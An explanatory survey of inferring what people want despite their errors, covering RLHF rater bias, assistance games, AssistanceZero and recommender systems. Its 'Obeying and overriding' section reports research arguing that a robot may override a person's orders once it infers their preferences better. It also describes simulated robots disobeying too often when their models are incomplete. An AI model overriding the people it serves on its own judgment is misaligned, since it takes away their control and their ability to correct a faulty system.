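No model of human error will be perfect, so reward inference is useful only if small faults in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal, two models can be almost identical in every situation and still lead to very different inferred rewards. The proof changes the model's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. This barely affects the overall behaviour the model predicts, but it changes the probability of every action in the data.

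Real people's biases are unlikely to single out the recorded actions in this way. Hong and colleagues show that a condition called strong log-concavity rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then limited:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

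Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. For a noisily rational choice between two options with β = 1, c can't exceed 0.25. At that value, a divergence of 0.01 limits the squared error to 0.08. Near-perfect choosers are again hard to learn from. If some possible rewards would make the choice 99% certain, c is at most 0.01 and the limit rises to 2, which may be too loose to be useful.

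The researchers also tested the idea with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer inferred the pad's position from an imitation model of their play. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as the observer's assumptions moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation model.

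Inferring the position of a landing pad is easier than inferring a person's values, because the position is a single number. The result doesn't conflict with the failures in *Human irrationality*, because assuming noisy rationality is a large error when someone is strongly short-sighted. Hong and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on the limit when its condition doesn't hold could get a very bad estimate without noticing.

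### Cognitive bias in preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), language model developers infer rewards on a large scale from raters' comparisons of answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common faults in these comparisons: raters favour longer answers, prefer fluent but wrong answers, and change their standards over time.

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model with β = 1 learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher, and more comparisons make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could shift a whole set of ratings in one direction, even if every rater judges independently. The paper presents this as a plausible effect that developers should test for.

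In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

Here t is the threshold where the discount sets in, and k is how abruptly it does. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. If three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the sound one, an ordinary reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If the three biased choices get a β of 0.02 and the sound choice gets 0.98, the best fit puts the sound answer about 3.6 points ahead.

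The correction works only because β differs between the two sides. If the judge gave all four comparisons the same low β, the best fit would still favour the biased answer, and by a wider margin, because the choices determine only β times the difference. The judge therefore has to assess the answer the rater chose, not just whether the question is likely to elicit bias.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, each with one sound and one biased answer. They created the ratings themselves and varied how often the ratings favoured the biased answer. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training.

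| Biased to sound ratings | Sound answers after training with fixed β | Sound answers after training with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. Compared with training with fixed β, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were systematically wrong, so the method needs some correct answers to start from.

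These questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. When raters compare the tone of two letters, a judge that discounts their choices as biased may be replacing their taste with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism but defend the method for biases that psychologists have long studied.

### What raters believe about the model

A rater can compare two answers carefully and still give feedback that trains a system badly, because the better choice may depend on what the system can do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers it because they overestimate how well the car drives, training on that preference could lead the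 car to drive off the cliff.

The researchers simulated this on a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. A simulated rater compared paths based on an assumption about that share, which could be wrong. The table shows the agent's average score after training.

| Share of random moves the rater assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
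|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the rater's belief was correct, but the agent with 10% random moves did better when the rater assumed perfect control.

To test whether real raters think this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Before comparing them, some people watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it crash, and some watched nothing. After quality checks, the analysis included 46 people from each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group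 differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

The study involved cars, but the same problem could arise with language models. A rater who overestimates a coding agent might prefer its plan to rewrite a whole program over a small repair the agent could finish. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour before they judge it. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could steer the ratings by choosing which ones to show.

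### People who are still learning what they like

Someone new to films may try several genres before finding out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models such a person as noisily rational with respect to their current estimates of each option's reward, which gradually approach the true values. The observer infers the rewards from how often the person has chosen each option. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root, so four times as many choices cut it by about half.

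The guarantee requires noisy choices, because someone who always picks thrillers reveals nothing about how they rank the other genres. The observer also has to know β, and the guarantee is weak for options that the person rarely chooses. The paper proves these results but doesn't test them on people.

Early choices distort the estimate for a long time. Suppose someone with β = 1 watches 30 films split evenly among thrillers, comedies and documentaries, and then settles on 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. The settled choices imply that a thriller is worth 1.79 more to them than a documentary. After 30 settled choices, the full record implies a difference of only 0.77, and after 300 it still implies only 1.56. Dropping the early films would fix this, but the observer would have to judge from the choices alone when the person had stopped learning.

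## Helping a person who makes mistakes

An assistant has to infer a person's goals from behaviour that includes mistakes, and then act on those goals. A model that accurately represents the mistakes helps it interpret the behaviour. If the assistant also used that model to choose its own actions, it would repeat the person's mistakes on their behalf.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem as a game for two cooperating players, which later work calls an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same reward, which depends on something only the person knows, written θ (theta). At each step, both act and see what the other did. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and, as in reward inference, uses its model of the person to update these probabilities after each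 of the person's actions. It then takes the action with the highest average reward across the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an office worker wants coffee on 95% of mornings and tea on the rest, and presses the wrong button on the drinks machine 10% of the time. Today they press "tea". A machine that accounts for the error rate calculates a 68% chance that they want coffee, so it should pour coffee or ask. A machine that assumes perfect behaviour would calculate a 100% chance that they want tea. A machine that imitated the worker would choose the wrong drink 10% of the time, even when it had correctly identified the right one.

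An apparent mistake may be a person's way of showing an AI system what they want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so making one of each looks like a small error. But if the person makes two staples, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

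People who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to act differently than they would alone. In simulations with people who changed their behavior to teach a robot, the robot did best when it expected them to be moderately noisy rather than random or perfect.

Solving these games exactly is hard because the machine has to plan for everything it might later learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact method for cases where a single step can resolve the machine's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient procedures for a person and a machine to both learn near-optimal strategies over many rounds.

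### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built an assistant for a much larger game. A player builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20 goals.

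The researchers compared eight models of human behavior for training the assistant. Two used reinforcement learning to pursue the reward directly, and one of these roughly represented a noisily rational builder. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses. The other three combined imitation with search, using the method that Jacob and colleagues had applied to chess and Diplomacy. The table shows the best model of each kind that used the recordings, with log loss measured on people building alone.

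| Human model | Log loss | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking planner | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Search corrected enough of these errors to bring the model close to human speed. When search gave more weight to reward, the model built faster than people did in the first ten minutes and predicted their actions less well.

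Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested every assistant with all eight models. Imitation with search produced the best assistants, and the two reward-seeking models produced the worst. A designer who wants a helpful assistant should therefore train it with a human model that resembles people both in its individual actions and in how much it gets done.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed to train a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's move. With the simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's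 actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced them only to 241.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with the expert helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. The study with people tested AssistanceZero trained with only one human model, which combined imitation with search, so the ranking of human models rests on simulations.

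### When to intervene

In Minecraft the person's goal is a fixed blueprint. An assistant in ordinary life also has to decide whether to stop someone from doing something that looks wrong. If preventing a mistake saves 10 and a needless interruption costs 2, then with a probability p that the action is a mistake:

expected gain from intervening = 10p − 2(1 − p)

This is positive when p exceeds 2/12, or about 17%.

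The calculation needs accurate probabilities for uncommon errors. If the true chance of a mistake is 20%, intervening gains 0.4 on average. A human model run at temperature 0.5 would put the chance at 5.9%, so the assistant would stay silent.

Whether an AI system should interrupt someone can change if the apparent mistake may be what the person wants. An email program might see someone about to write to the whole company and estimate a 30% chance that they meant to write to one colleague. If interrupting gains 10 points when the message is a mistake and loses 2 when it isn't, it gains 1.6 points on average. But if half of the messages the program counts as mistakes are deliberate, the chance of a mistake is only 15%, and interrupting loses 0.2 points on average.

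The harm from a wrong intervention can change too. A person can dismiss a needless warning in a second, but blocking a message they meant to send might do 30 units of harm instead of 2. Blocking is then worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 30/40, or 75%. More observation may not show whether the person is making a mistake, because behaviour alone can't distinguish a repeated mistake from a preference.

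Asking is often better than acting or staying silent. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 15% and a short question counts as a loss of 0.5. The average net gain from asking is 1.0 if the person always notices the mistake when asked, and 0.25 if they notice it half the time. But questions become less useful as they become more frequent, because people stop reading a warning they see every day.

### Obeying and overriding

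An explicit order is stronger evidence of what someone wants than a guess from their behaviour, but people sometimes give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" studies a robot that receives an order in each round, infers from all the orders so far how much the person cares about each feature of the options, and then decides whether to obey. If its model of the person is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. A robot that always obeys carries out every mistaken order, whereas one that infers preferences from many orders can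 average the mistakes out.

The less rational the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding them. The robot also takes longer to learn what they want, because their orders are noisier evidence. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one available.

This case for overriding depends on whether the robot's model includes what the person cares about. Suppose a passenger can take three routes: 20 minutes with a £2 toll, 30 minutes with a £4 toll, or 40 minutes with a £6 toll. They order the robot to take the middle one because it is the only route without a tunnel. If the robot's model includes only time and tolls, no weighting of the two makes the middle route better than both others, because it is exactly halfway between them on both counts. The robot will treat the order as a mistake and drive the passenger through a tunnel.

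In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that failed to consider some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

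An error in the assumed noise level, β, did less harm. If the robot picked the feature weights that made the orders most probable, a wrong β rescaled all the weights equally and left its choices unchanged. A robot that also used starting probabilities for the weights was better in theory, but a wrong β could change its choices.

The researchers also gave the robot a way to detect an incomplete model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the weights inferred from each order alone would have led it to do what the person asked. If the model is complete, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this prevented much of the harm from missing features and did not worsen the results when the model was complete. The check can't distinguish a missing feature from a systematic error, but it makes the robot defer in both cases.

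This analysis assumes noisily rational people and separate rounds, and the study tested no real people. It also leaves out reasons to defer that don't depend on the quality of one decision. A person who keeps control can correct a faulty system, and may care about making the decision themselves. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

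### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems err in the opposite direction, by treating whatever people do as what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

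In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, the user's considered self still wants more with probability q. Separately, an impulse carries the user on to the next item with probability p, whether or not they want it. Each wanted item is worth v, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. On average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

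The user stops visiting if the net benefit would be negative. With q = 0.8, v = 1.4 and W = 1, stronger impulses have these effects:

| Chance that impulse carries the user on | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 67% | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that maximizes viewing would choose the third row, where the user gains nothing. It could also reach seven items without any impulsive viewing, by offering content that holds the user's considered interest for longer, and the net benefit would then be 2.8. The viewing figures are the same in both cases, so even a platform that cares only about its users can't use those figures to tell whether it is helping. An accurate model of clicks is still useful for forecasting clicks, but it is a mistake to use the forecast as the goal.

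*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for this gap on Twitter. The study collected the tweets that 806 users would have seen under the site's engagement-based ranking and those they would have seen in date order, and asked the users which ones they wanted to see. The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier and more hostile towards political opponents. Users liked its choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18).

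The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences can therefore be biased too.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested recommendations directly in an experiment with 6,488 people. Some received the news article that a model predicted they would actually want to read, and others the one they would ideally want to read. Where the two differed, the results were:

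| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Each person received only one article and had to read it regardless of what they chose, so the benefit could be smaller in a feed where people can scroll past what they ideally want.

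Asking people what they want also takes skill. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their own description. People who revised their description without an interviewer showed almost no preference for the new version.

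The largest field experiment used the designers' standard instead of each user's. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, promoting content such as posts that appeal to supporters of both political parties. Among 9,386 participants, including a control group, the five new rankings reduced hostility between the two parties' supporters by about 0.03 standard deviations on average compared with the usual feeds. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't measurably change. A ranking can therefore improve something its designers value without making its users feel better off.

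Attempts to improve people's behaviour can also change the recommendation system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign for socially beneficial content on one platform. The system learned from people's behaviour during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging afterwards, which its managers had not intended. None of these studies shows what happens over many months when a live feed is ranked by each user's own stated preferences.

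### What people would want on reflection

Both clicks and survey answers can rest on false beliefs. Many philosophers have therefore proposed a further standard: what the person would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. Peter Railton's paper *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

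Eliezer Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. "Coherent" means the system should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict or where the extrapolation is too uncertain.

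One objection is that there may be no single answer. Someone who spends a year in a monastery and then a year in a bank may end up with different values from someone who does them in reverse order. David Sobel and Connie Rosati also argued in the 1990s that nobody could grasp every life they might lead, because some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, a person can't know firsthand both a lifelong faith and a life without any thought of religion.

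Defenders can reply that a system needs only the conclusions a person would reach whichever way their reflection went. Lonnie, for example, would choose clear fluids whichever medical fact he learned first. This reply works well for simple mistakes, but it may leave the system little to act on in questions such as how to balance family and career, where people most want guidance.

Another objection is that a perfectly informed version of someone might find their ordinary pleasures dull, and it is unclear why that version's tastes should govern the actual person's life. Railton's version partly avoids this by asking what the informed self would want for the actual person in their circumstances. The informed Lonnie might hate clear fluids and still recommend them to the actual Lonnie. But this works only if the informed self cares about the actual one, and a designer who builds that concern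 into the definition has added a value that didn't come from reflection.

A model of what a person would want with full information and perfect reasoning is also hard to test. A designer can compare a model of people's actual behavior with what they do, but can't observe anyone in that ideal state. Errors in the idealized model could go unnoticed, or the designer's own opinions could pass for the user's deeper wishes. Smaller corrections are easier to check. If an assistant predicts that Lonnie wouldn't ask for milk if he knew he was dehydrated, it can tell him and see whether he still asks. If he does, the prediction was wrong or he has a reason that the assistant doesn't know.

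### Acting in someone's name

An agent that writes, buys or negotiates for someone has to decide which of that person's habits to keep. One that minimizes spending would treat its user's consistently generous tips as a systematic error and stop leaving them, but they are probably a preference. Paying the same bill twice is almost certainly a mistake, because the user gets nothing for the second payment.

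A person's habits matter more when other people see the agent's work as that person's own. If someone writes short, blunt letters, a warm and elaborate one misrepresents them to the reader. The agent can still correct a misspelt name or a wrong date. When it drafts a letter to a politician, it can point out that a figure is false, but it shouldn't soften the opinion the figure was meant to support.

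Variety can be a habit too. Suppose someone has soup for lunch on 50% of days, curry on 30% and salad on 20%. An agent that always picks the most common choice would order soup every day. If it instead sampled independently each day, it would match the proportions over time but might order curry three days running, which this person never does. The agent needs a model that takes recent meals into account.

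When the agent can't tell a habit from a mistake, it can describe the pattern and its downside once and remember the user's answer. For example, it could say, "You renew this subscription every year but haven't used it since March," and leave the decision to the user. Until the user answers, the agent should usually continue a low-stakes, reversible habit, because a needless change may annoy the user more than the habit hurts them. It should wait for confirmation before taking a high-stakes, irreversible step, such as selling a house at a price the user seems to have mistyped.
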